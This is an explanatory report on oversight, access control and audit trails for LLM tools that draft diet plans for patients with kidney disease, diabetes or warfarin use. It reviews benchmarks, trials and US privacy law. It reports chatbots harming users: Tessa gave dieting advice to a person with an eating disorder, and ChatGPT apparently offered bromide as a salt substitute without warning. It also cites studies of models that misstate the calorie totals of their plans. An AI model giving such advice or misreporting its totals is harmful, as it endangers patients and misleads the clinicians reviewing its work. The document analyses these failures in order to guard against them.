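# Human oversight, access control and audit logging for LLM recommendation tools in health and nutrition care

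## How a nutrition recommendation tool works and where it can harm

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that writes an answer to whatever text it receives. It can write a diet plan in seconds from a patient's laboratory results, medicines and eating habits, and researchers have built tools around LLMs to do this for people with chronic disease. These tools are appealing partly because nutrition professionals are in short supply. *NutriOrion* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one such tool, cites a worldwide ratio of 1 to 5,000 for these professionals. The work is also slow, because a nutrition specialist draws on medical records, body measurements, laboratory results and dietary information (Belkhouribchia and Pen, *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, 2025) and must reconcile them with current guidelines.

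A recommendation tool is the whole deployed system, including the LLM, patient data, food and guideline sources, instructions, checks, the reviewer's screen and storage. The tool produces drafts, and human-in-the-loop review requires a qualified person to approve, change or reject each one before it takes effect. Access control limits what each person or program can see or do. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone later trace each action to the person or program that took it, the data used and the version of the model.

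Researchers who build these tools have mostly not addressed how to govern them. *Generative AI in Precision Nutrition* (Abdur Rahman, Dedousis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies but did not assess compliance and policy governance, because none of the studies included any.

### Why diet advice can injure a patient

Advice to eat more vegetables and less salt rarely harms healthy adults, but it can harm patients whose illness or medication limits what they can safely eat. The foods that are dangerous for these patients are often ones that general guidelines recommend.

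Potassium is the standard example. Healthy kidneys remove excess potassium. In chronic kidney disease, it can build up in the blood and cause serious heart problems, according to *Diabetes and Kidney Disease*, a guide from CDC, the US public health agency. Oranges, potatoes, tomatoes, whole-grain bread and many salt substitutes are high in potassium. The Indian Health Service, the US agency that provides care to Native Americans, warns that foods labelled "low sodium" may contain these substitutes. A draft recommendation to replace white rice with brown and table salt with a substitute would follow ordinary healthy-eating advice, but both changes would raise a kidney patient's potassium.

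Changes in vitamin K intake can harm patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Vitamin K works against the drug, and doctors track the balance with a blood test called the INR, which rises as blood takes longer to clot. According to University of Iowa Health Care's *What do I need to know about my diet?*, more vitamin K can lower the INR and raise the risk of a clot, while less can raise the INR and the risk of bleeding. Patients may eat foods high in vitamin K, such as kale, but need to eat about the same amount of them each week. A new diet plan changes what they eat, and *Vitamin K and Warfarin* (2024), a patient handout, advises people to contact whoever manages their warfarin after any big change in diet because the dose may need adjusting.

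Insulin lowers blood sugar, and the dose assumes a certain carbohydrate intake. If a plan cuts carbohydrate but the dose stays the same, blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Reduced kidney function can also cause low blood sugar, according to *Kidney-Friendly Foods to Correct Hypoglycemia*, published by the dialysis company DaVita. The usual remedy is at least 15 grams of carbohydrate, but orange juice, a common choice, is high in potassium.

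Calorie targets are harmless to many people but risky for those with an eating disorder. In a clinical sample cited in *Calorie tracking and energy balance*, 73% of MyFitnessPal users with a diagnosed eating disorder reported that the app contributed, at least in part, to maintaining their symptoms. This figure is based on self-reports from people who were already ill. Results from wider surveys vary. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* includes one study that found a clear association between calorie-tracking apps and disordered eating (a standardised coefficient of 0.43) and another that found almost none (0.04). Such associations cannot show whether the app use or the disordered eating came first. Still, *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* includes two studies in which participants followed an app's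 calorie limit without question, and the concern has since extended to chatbots, as Chatterjee and Rascoe reported in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (2026).

### An invented clinic and one of its patients

Suppose four dietitians at a hypothetical kidney clinic review 500 drafts a week from a recommendation tool, which is 125 each, or 25 per working day. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that 6% of the drafts, or 30 a week, contain a clinically important error, meaning one that could injure a patient who followed the draft or force a change of treatment. Each dietitian would see seven or eight of these a week among more than 100 sound drafts. The clinic's detection rate is the share of the 30 that reviewers catch and correct.

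One reason to count serious errors separately, instead of giving each draft an overall mark, is that clear writing and good fibre content do not offset a dangerous dose of potassium. Ruíz Núñez (2026), in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, proposes "critical safety flags" for advice to cancer patients, which disqualify an answer whatever its other merits.

One of the invented clinic's patients has chronic kidney disease and type 2 diabetes and takes warfarin. Almost every food choice for this patient involves two of the three. Whole-grain bread is suitable for diabetes but not for kidney disease, and extra spinach may help with diabetes but interfere with warfarin. Alberta Health Services' *Healthy Eating for People with Diabetes and Kidney Disease* lists bananas and navel oranges as fruits to avoid and rules out starfruit entirely because it is dangerous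 in kidney disease. It refers patients to a doctor or pharmacist about grapefruit, which is low in potassium but changes how many medicines work.

### One request, from the record to the patient and back

A dietitian at the invented clinic asks the tool for a week of meals for this patient. The tool first collects data. NutriOrion, the system that Wu and colleagues built, takes in body measurements, laboratory values, medicines, diet history and social circumstances. If the latest potassium result is four months old, or if the clinic's medicine list lacks the warfarin that another hospital prescribed, the plan will be wrong even if every later step runs perfectly. Dergaa, Ben Othman and colleagues (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Dietitian*, point out that an LLM may produce a plausible meal plan with no verified information about kidney function or medicines. A reader cannot tell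 from the plan's text that this information is missing.

Next comes retrieval, which means fetching records or documents and placing them in the LLM's input so that its answer can draw on them. NutriOrion cuts guidelines into short passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages of similar meaning lie close together. It converts the query in the same way and takes the three closest passages. Closeness in meaning does not make a passage right for the patient. A query about high blood pressure will tend to find DASH, a diet for hypertension that calls for plenty of potassium, when a kidney patient may need to restrict it. Wu and colleagues name this very conflict and deal with it by scoring each health problem $j$:

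$S(j) = w_{sev}\,\sigma_{sev}(j) + w_{urg}\,\sigma_{urg}(j) + w_{mod}\,\sigma_{mod}(j)$

The three $\sigma$ terms rate the problem's severity, its urgency, and how far treatment can modify it, each from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ set how much each rating counts. The tool ranks the problems by $S$ and builds the plan around the one with the highest score. This ranking determines which problem the plan emphasizes, but it does not set an upper limit on potassium, which is what matters for the invented patient.

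Retrieval also supplies the food data, which can introduce errors. In *Nutri-ATLAS*, Kallakuri, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant built on the US Department of Agriculture's food database and caution that foods with similar names may differ substantially in nutrients. A food's potassium content depends on whether it is fresh, frozen, cooked or canned, so a single figure for "potatoes" is of limited use. Vitamin K is even harder to track because it does not appear on food labels.

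The tool then combines instructions, patient data and retrieved passages into a prompt, the full text sent to the model. The model's answer may neglect a vital restriction if it is one of dozens of facts in a long prompt. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing the job among ten "agents", each an LLM with its own role and a smaller part of the data. If an outside company hosts the model, the prompt also creates a privacy risk because it carries details of the patient's diagnoses and medicines outside the clinic.

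The model writes the draft, which may contain arithmetic errors or hallucinations, which are fabricated or unsupported statements. Even if every sentence is correct, the draft may omit the one interaction that matters. A review by Abdur Rahman and colleagues, which covers studies up to the end of 2025, describes off-the-shelf LLMs as ill-suited to strict arithmetic and safety verification. Models have improved a great deal since the earlier of those studies, but ordinary code adds up the potassium in a day's meals exactly, so there is little reason to have an LLM do it.

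Automatic checks come next, and they vary widely in strength. NutriOrion looks up the patient's medicines in DailyMed, the US database of drug labels, extracts the food warnings and adds them to the final prompt as prohibitions. Wu and colleagues describe the result as valid "by construction", but in their own test, 12.1% of the 132 plans they could evaluate broke a drug-food rule. Warfarin accounted for most of the violations. They attribute the problem to mismatched vocabulary, since a label may warn against foods rich in vitamin K without listing spinach or kale, and a rule that searches for the label's words then misses those foods. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably connect kale with vitamin K unaided. But a model may still not follow a prohibition in its prompt. Kallakuri and colleagues instead remove candidate foods that violate safety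 restrictions such as allergies, and use preferences only to rank the rest.

The warfarin check has a further problem. Wu and colleagues counted leafy greens as a violation for people on the drug, whereas clinics ask those patients to keep their intake steady. Banning spinach could harm a patient who has eaten it every day for years and whose INR has stabilised on that diet. A proper check would compare the vitamin K in the draft with the patient's usual intake, which requires a diet history that few records hold in usable form.

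The draft now reaches the dietitian, who can judge only what the screen shows. If it shows the meals without the potassium result and the medicine list, the dietitian can confirm little more than that the meals look reasonable. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking, also weakens the review, particularly late in the day after two dozen drafts.

After approval, the plan goes to the patient, who may fall ill and stop eating but keep taking the same medicines. It also goes into the patient's record. NutriOrion writes its plans as nutrition orders in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, so that hospital software can read them. If a recorded plan contains an error, such as a mistaken potassium limit, the tool may treat it as an established fact about the patient the next time it runs.

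### Tessa and the bromide case

In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tested it. Tessa advised her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Much of this would pass as ordinary slimming advice, which made it dangerous for Tessa's users. Morris reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (2023) that NEDA took the chatbot offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots, and conceded that Tessa "may have given" harmful information.

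Anyone buying such a tool should look at how the advice got into Tessa. The researchers who designed it gave it only prewritten answers, but in 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that generated new ones. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says nobody told NEDA and that it would have refused. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa was urging users to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws says that text came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says NEDA itself reported an incident in early 2023, but Thompson does not know which incident he means. The parties could have settled most of these disputes quickly with a log that tied every answer to a software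 version and to the script or model that produced it.

A 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months, as Live Science reported in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* when his doctors published the case in August 2025. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent time under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal upper limit of 7.3, according to Illingworth (2026) in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*.

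It is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed to this. The man told his doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, but they never obtained the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no health warning or question about the purpose. The doctors thought the swap probably made sense for cleaning. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the error, but he found their answers incomplete.

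### Three failures and the safeguard for each

Both incidents involved consumer chatbots whose answers reached readers without review by a qualified person. A clinic can have a dietitian review the tool's advice before patients see it. This review is meant to catch wrong advice that the automatic checks miss, such as the brown rice and salt substitute recommended for the invented patient.

Patient data can leak even when the advice is correct. A receptionist might open a draft out of curiosity, retrieval might pull in the laboratory results of another patient with the same surname, or a supplier might keep copies of prompts containing diagnoses. Much of this material is protected health information under US law, which places duties on whoever holds it. Access control is meant to prevent these leaks, since a dietitian's review of drafts will not.

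Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what happened, as with Tessa's snack advice and the missing ChatGPT conversation. If the invented patient has a serious bleed a month after starting the new plan, the clinic will want to know whether the plan cut the patient's vitamin K, which INR result the tool had read, and whether the dietitian edited the draft or approved it unchanged. Without an audit trail, the clinic has only the final plan on file, so it cannot answer these questions or tell how many of that week's other 499 drafts had the same fault.

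The safeguards also conflict with each other. A dietitian needs to see most of the patient's record to judge a draft recommendation, which widens access to the record. An audit trail detailed enough to explain a bleed contains a second copy of the patient's medication list and laboratory results, which also needs protection.

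## What benchmark results show about readiness for patients

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models on equal terms. In most nutrition benchmarks, models answer exam questions for dietitians, estimate the nutrients in a meal, or write answers that experts rate. A company selling a recommendation tool will probably quote a score from one of these, but the clinic needs to know whether its own patients will be safe, and better off, if they follow advice that the tool drafts and its dietitians approve.

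### What the usual tests measure

Exam questions mostly test knowledge. Leading models answer many dietitian exam questions correctly, although Kallakuri and colleagues note that accuracy varies with the prompt, the difficulty and the subject. Exam questions also include every fact needed to answer them, while patients' records rarely do. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT scored 84% on a nutrition-literacy test, higher than a reference group of Taiwanese college students. When 30 senior dietitians judged ChatGPT's advice on specific scenarios, the advice fully met the requirements in only 7.5% to 37.6% of cases.

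Nutrient estimation is closer to a dietitian's daily work. NutriBench, one of the first large benchmarks for this task, gives a model a plain-language meal description and scores its estimates of energy, carbohydrate, protein and fat. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), a paper on training models to make such estimates, includes a typical item describing 100 grams of gluten-free granola with almond butter, for which the correct answer is 60 grams of carbohydrate. *NutriMLLM* (2026) presents a model built for nutrient analysis, the larger version of which had an average percentage error on NutriBench of about 46% for carbohydrate and 47% for energy. An error of that size on the granola would exceed 15 grams of carbohydrate, the usual dose for treating low blood sugar. NutriBench also doesn't score estimates of potassium or vitamin K, the two nutrients that matter most to the invented patient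 who has kidney disease and takes warfarin.

In *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson gave GPT-4o 100 questions that dietitians had already answered on public websites. Practising dietitians scored each answer as a whole, without knowing its source. The AI answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for quality and 4.62 for empathy, while the dietitians' answers averaged 2.56 and 3.21. Raters scored 96% of the AI answers "good" or better for quality, compared with 3% of the dietitians' answers.

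Raters scored 97 of 100 answers by qualified dietitians below "good", a surprising result that the study's design may explain. Four raters saw only AI answers and four others saw only human answers, so there is no way to tell whether the human answers were weaker or their raters were stricter. The dietitians had also written their answers informally, for public websites, without knowing they would be graded. The "quality" score combined clinical accuracy with readability, and the raters left no comments from which to count factual errors. The study is decent evidence that dietitians find GPT-4o's prose clear and kind, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was right more often.

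Most tests also ask each question only once. Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues asked 30 questions about diet and heart disease three times each in *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*. Asked how to reduce sodium, the search-based chatbot Perplexity gave a limit of 1,500 milligrams a day in one answer and 2,000 in another. GPT-4o scored 0.09 out of 1 for consistency. When the researchers used retrieval to supply Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with passages from the American Heart Association's guidelines, its score for appropriate answers rose from 0.48 to 0.83, and the raters found no harmful answers. But three of the paper's authors rated the answers. The supplied text also explicitly covered 28 of the 30 questions, and a clinic's patients will ask more questions that no guideline answers.

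All these tests score the model's output before anyone reviews it, so they cannot show how many errors a dietitian would catch. No patients follow the recommended diets, so the tests also cannot show whether people would stick to them or how the diets would affect their health. The tests don't assess privacy protection either, because the people in the questions are invented or anonymous.

### Recalculating the diet plans

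A diet plan is a better test than a single answer because researchers can enter its foods into dietary software and calculate what the menu actually contains. Several groups did this in 2026.

Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, came closest to clinical conditions. They used the anonymised records of six women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition often accompanied by insulin resistance. In March 2026 they gave each case to the free versions of four chatbots and asked for a three-day plan with daily totals. They made each request three times, each in a fresh session, producing 216 daily menus. A dietitian who did not know which chatbot had written each menu then entered its foods into the software.

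The researchers measured the error as a mean absolute percentage:

$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{D_i - R_i}{R_i}\right|$

Here $D_i$ is the total in the model's output for menu $i$, $R_i$ is the total the software calculated for that menu, and $n$ is the number of menus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error for energy, at 10.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest error for every nutrient, including 138% for carbohydrate, and its stated energy totals averaged 531 kcal a day more than its menus contained.

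The formula uses absolute values so that an overstatement of 400 kcal on Monday and an understatement of 400 kcal on Tuesday don't cancel out. Mistral 2.0's errors varied more from menu to menu than Claude's, even though its average energy bias was smaller (82 kcal compared with 190). A clinic should ask a supplier for the spread of the errors as well as the average.

Çalık and colleagues also looked for "masked low-energy" plans, which are labelled as providing at least 1,400 kcal a day but contain fewer than 1,200. Diets at or below 1,200 kcal call for professional supervision, but a woman following one of these plans would believe she was eating a moderate diet. Two dietitians examined the first plan each model wrote for each woman, and all six of Gemini's were masked low-energy plans.

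The models produced different plans when the researchers repeated a request. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when repeated plans for the same patient differ much less than plans for different patients. ChatGPT scored 0.76 for energy and 0.83 for protein. The other three models scored below 0.5 on every nutrient, which the researchers class as poor. These figures are imprecise because they come from only six patients, but they suggest that a dietitian who requested the same plan twice could get two quite different diets.

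Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, tested longer plans and, in ChatGPT's case, a newer model. In May 2026 he asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for 35 days of meals for a healthy young adult in Poland, at 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal a day. Every set of menus fell short of its calorie target, by 284 to 546 kcal a day. The number of days within 10% of the target ranged from none in the worst set to 13 of 35 in the best. Dobrowolski suspects that some of the shortfall is cooking fat that the models left off the menu, so people who fried their food would eat more calories than the software counted.

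Dobrowolski also checked vitamins and minerals, and his potassium results show how a good score for healthy people can mislead a kidney clinic. ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal menus averaged 3.74 grams of potassium a day. He counted a day as inadequate if it had less than 3.5 grams. A minimum is appropriate for healthy adults, but the invented kidney patient may need to limit potassium, so the days that met the minimum could be dangerous for that patient.

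*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) compares diet plans from five chatbots with a dietitian's. The researchers asked each chatbot for a three-day weight-loss plan for each of four fictional 15-year-olds, two overweight and two with obesity. The abstract refers to 60 three-day plans, but five chatbots and four profiles give 20 three-day plans, or 60 daily menus. The chatbots' menus averaged 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's. Carbohydrate supplied only 32% to 36% of their energy, below the 45% to 65% that guidelines recommend for adolescents.

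Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The researchers asked the chatbots for weight loss without giving a calorie target, whereas the dietitian followed guidelines and planned no calorie deficit for the two overweight teenagers and one of about 500 kcal for the two with obesity. The statistics are also inconsistent, because the researchers say they averaged the three days of each plan, which would leave 20 observations, but their significance test uses 60. The energy gap is large enough that these problems could change its size but not its direction. A real teenager would probably phrase the request much as the researchers did, and menus that far below a growing child's needs are risky however the request is worded.

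*Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools* (Karakas, Calik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern of low energy, low carbohydrate and too little fibre in plans for type 2 diabetes. This is weaker evidence than a fully independent confirmation, because this study, the adolescent study and the six-patient study share authors and a university department in Istanbul.

The largest audit found a low average risk in GPT-5's dietary plans, but many of its plans for pregnant women declared too few calories. Liu, Tao and Tu (2026), in *Auditing Nutritional and Behavioral Risk in Large Language Model–Generated Dietary Recommendations*, had GPT-5 write 2,464 three-day plans covering 308 combinations of user, dietary goal and tone. They scored each plan for nutritional deviations (weighted 0.6) and risky language such as "detox" or "cheat day" (weighted 0.4). The average risk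 score was 0.008 and the median was zero. Yet 26.3% of the plans for women in the second trimester declared less than 2,200 kcal a day, the minimum the researchers had set for that group. This barely affected the average because it covered 11 types of user. For the other four models, 54% to 84% of pregnancy plans were under the minimum.

Liu and colleagues scored the models' stated totals, which may be wrong, so they also checked a small sample against the listed foods. Stated energy was within 10% of the energy in those foods in 13 of the 23 plans they could evaluate. Two weaker models typically overstated energy, GPT-4o mini by 21% and Qwen3-32B by 42%. With a 42% overstatement, a pregnancy plan with a stated total of 2,200 kcal would contain about 1,550 kcal.

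Abdur Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which two older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, closely matched an expert's calorie targets for 52 simulated patients with diabetes, some of whom also had kidney disease. Writing a menu whose foods add up to the target seems to be harder, so a clinic should have software check the totals whichever model it buys.

### How a plan with wrong totals earns a high rating

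Çalık and colleagues had the same two dietitians rate plans for clinical appropriateness. Claude's plans had the highest median score of the four models, 92.5 out of 100. But on average, the amount of fat listed in those plans was 27 grams a day too low, and the amount of carbohydrate was 31 grams too high. Both raters confirmed at least one red flag in five of the six plans, usually an unbalanced share of fat.

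The scoring method explains much of this. The dietitians scored ten items from 0 to 2, and the researchers converted the sum to a percentage. Only some items concerned numbers, while others covered clarity, the absence of dogmatic claims and referral to a professional, all of which LLMs handle well. A plan that scored zero for the consistency of its reported values, or for ignoring the patient's laboratory results, would still get 90% if it had full marks on the other nine items.

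The two dietitians' total scores agreed well, but they disagreed most where judgement matters most, on whether a plan suited the woman's metabolic profile. They gave the same score on that question only half the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They never both judged a recommendation to conflict with a patient's metabolic profile, but this is weak reassurance when they agreed so little. They also could not have found a conflict with a patient's own medicines, because the researchers' prompts left out medicines, supplements, allergies and usual diet.

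Small tests can also miss important errors. At the invented clinic, 6% of drafts contain a clinically important error. If the clinic tested 24 drafts, the number that these dietitians rated, the chance of finding no such error would be $0.94^{24}$, or about 23%. A supplier could therefore honestly report that a test found no such errors and still deliver 30 drafts a week that contain them.

### A seven-week trial with 81 people

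Zhang and colleagues distinguish five levels of evidence: technical validity, validity in new populations, effects on clinical measures, performance in routine use, and outcomes that matter to patients, such as disease or death. They warn against treating evidence at one level as proof of another. The diet-plan studies are all at the technical level. Li and colleagues went further and gave an LLM to people trying to change their diets.

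In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) added two LLM features to a chatbot that read people's food diaries and reported on their intake with prewritten templates. One feature reworded the templates to vary the conversation. The other offered counselling when a user described a difficulty such as eating under stress. It restated the problem, offered comfort, pointed to something positive and suggested a next step.

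Both features did well in tests before the trial. Twenty native English speakers preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time and found 72% of them more natural. For the counselling, the researchers fine-tuned six models on about 2,400 dietary struggles and some 100,000 supportive replies that experts had annotated. They chose Llama 3 8B, a small model that fitted their hardware and answered within seconds, because it came first on two of the three measures of similarity to the reference replies and its own replies read as coherent and relevant.

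The trial ran from May to June 2024. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, flyers and direct contact, and 81 of the 87 who began completed all seven weeks. They assigned the versions at random, and 26 people had templates only, 27 had reworded messages, and 28 had reworded messages plus counselling. Participants recorded their meals daily, were expected to use the chatbot at least five times a week, and filled in a weekly questionnaire about their mood in return for vouchers.

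The main dietary measure was the percentage gap between what people ate and their personal goals. The average gap for calories shrank from 26.7% to 23.4% in the counselling group and from 22.0% to 21.3% in the template group, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$). Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant. The counselling group moved closer to its carbohydrate goals than the group with reworded messages alone. Mood did not differ significantly between the groups.

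Interest faded in every group, with participants sending 23 to 28 messages each in the first week and 10 to 13 in the last. The counselling group used the chatbot on significantly more days than the template group, but its version offered counselling every Friday, which may explain the difference. The researchers made 33 comparisons between groups across diet, mood and engagement, and found two significant results. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. They concluded, reasonably, that the LLM features had no consistent benefit.

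LLMs might still help people eat better despite this result. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. One of the users' complaints was that the advice was generic. The model was small even for 2024, and a current one would probably write less generic advice. The counselling feature did not use the food diaries, so it could not tailor its suggestions to what people ate. Many participants struggled with the component that interpreted their messages, which used older technology rather than the LLM. The researchers also excluded meal recommendations on safety grounds, although users wanted them, so the trial provides little evidence about a tool that drafts diet plans for a dietitian.

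The offline tests' failure to predict the result is harder to attribute to the model. These tests measure how closely a reply resembles an expert's, not whether the reader will eat less salt a month later, and a better model would raise the score without changing what it measures.

Later randomised trials of LLM diet advice are hard to find. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, a review from September 2026, describes most evaluations of chatbots and generative tools as small, short, non-randomised or focused on technical matters. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review from October 2026, consists largely of feasibility and descriptive studies. It includes only one formal comparison of the kind a clinic would want, a trial reported by Zhang and colleagues of an automated diabetes prevention program that learns from users' responses which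 advice to send. Among 368 participants, 31.7% of those with the program reached the combined target, compared with 31.9% of those with human coaches. The program met the trial's preset standard for being no worse than human coaching.

In another trial that Zhang and colleagues describe, 225 adults with prediabetes followed either a Mediterranean diet or one that a machine-learning model chose using predictions of their blood sugar. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell by 0.16 percentage points on the personalised diet and 0.08 on the Mediterranean one. Neither this system nor the one in the earlier trial was an LLM writing free text, so a supplier cannot cite these results as evidence for an LLM tool. The trials show that researchers can test software for dietary advice against human care or a standard diet, with measured outcomes, in a few hundred people.

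### Models alone and people using them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, shows how a model's knowledge can fail to reach the person using it. In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios of the kind people meet at home. They had to decide what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering), or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

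Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

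Information went missing both when people described the case to the models and when they chose among the models' suggestions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. People had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct. The conditions they finally listed were correct 39% of the time, barely better than the unsorted suggestions. Wording also mattered. Two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

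Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to real people's results. A supplier that tests its tool on simulated patients may therefore be measuring how well two models communicate with each other.

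The participants were healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms without a clinician's help. In a kidney clinic, by contrast, the tool draws on the patient's record and a dietitian reads the draft. Both weak points still have counterparts, because the record can lack the one medicine that matters and the dietitian must spot the bad suggestion in a plausible plan. Professional training may not be enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with an LLM only slightly outperformed doctors without one, while the LLM alone did better than both.

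### What newer models may change

Nearly all the models in these studies were free versions, small ones or products of 2024 and 2025, so some findings will probably not last. A stronger model should write better counselling than Llama 3 8B, and GPT-5's pregnancy plans already fell below the calorie minimum much less often than those of the other models in the same audit. Errors in declared totals should also shrink, especially if the tool calculates the totals with software. The calorie shortfall has been more persistent. GPT-5.5 still wrote menus 289 to 478 kcal a day below target in May 2026, though Dobrowolski used free accounts and deliberately wrote his prompts as a non-expert would.

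Bean and colleagues collected the Oxford data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using those models would do any better. A model that asked about missing symptoms might recover much of what people leave out. In seven of the 16 conversations that began with partial information, people added symptoms later, in some cases because the model asked. Testing whether newer models help people requires another study with people, since neither the exam questions nor the simulated patients predicted the Oxford result.

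Other findings result from the design of the test, so a better model would not change them. Repeating Ayres and colleagues' comparison with the best model available would still not separate differences between raters from differences between answers. Part of the gap in the adolescent study would remain as long as the chatbots and the dietitian had different goals.

The table shows what a clinic can infer from each kind of evidence a supplier presents. Even the strongest kind comes from patients elsewhere, so the clinic would still need silent running, in which the tool processes the clinic's own cases without showing anyone its output.

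| Evidence | What a good result permits a clinic to conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian exam questions | The model knows general nutrition facts. | Whether it applies them correctly to an incomplete record |
| Nutrient estimates from meal descriptions | The model estimates the tested nutrients to within the reported error. | Nutrients outside the test, such as potassium and vitamin K |
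| Expert ratings, as in Ayres and colleagues | Professionals find the answers clear and plausible. | How many factual errors the answers contain, and whether the totals are right |
| Repeated questions, as in Parameswaran and colleagues | The tool gives similar advice when asked again. | Whether the advice is right, since a tool can repeat the same error |
| Recalculated diet plans, as in Çalık and colleagues and Dobrowolski | The menus contain roughly what they declare, or what the user requested, for similar cases and prompts. | Conflicts with medicines, errors that reviewers miss, and whether patients follow the plan |
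| People using the model on written scenarios, as in Bean and colleagues | Users of that kind make better decisions with the model than without it. | How people behave when they are ill, and how dietitians would use it |
| Randomised trial in daily life, as in Li and colleagues | That version of the tool improved the measured outcome in those participants. | Rare harms, sicker patients and later versions of the tool |

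## Working out which laws apply to the tool

Which laws apply to a tool depends mostly on who runs it, who reads its output, what its maker claims it does, and where the patients live. The first mostly determines which US privacy law applies, the next two determine whether the tool is a medical device, and the last can add state and EU law. The same model with the same prompt can therefore be an unregulated aid in one setting and a medical device in another. Its benchmark scores have little bearing on which laws cover it.

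Three invented versions of one tool show how much the answers matter.

| Version | Who runs it | Who reads the output | What its maker claims | Where the patients live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic tool | The invented kidney clinic, which bills insurers electronically | Dietitians, who approve every draft | It drafts diet plans for kidney disease. | California |
| Hospital app | A hospital, through a supplier | Patients, with no review beforehand | It answers questions about a kidney diet. | California |
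| Consumer diet app | A company that sells subscriptions | Anyone who downloads it | It helps people eat well and manage their weight. | Every US state and the EU |

### HIPAA and the apps outside it

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to "covered entities": health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. A contractor that handles protected health information for a covered entity is a "business associate" and needs a written contract with that entity. The invented clinic bills electronically, so HIPAA applies, and the company that hosts the LLM becomes a business associate once prompts containing patients' details reach its servers. The same rules apply to the hospital app, even though patients use it on their own phones, because the supplier runs it for the hospital. A nutrition practice that takes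 only cash and never files an electronic claim can fall outside HIPAA even if it does the same clinical work.

HIPAA does not apply to the consumer app, even if its data is sensitive. If a patient asks the hospital to send laboratory results to the app, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but generally not the app's, because the app company does not work for the hospital.

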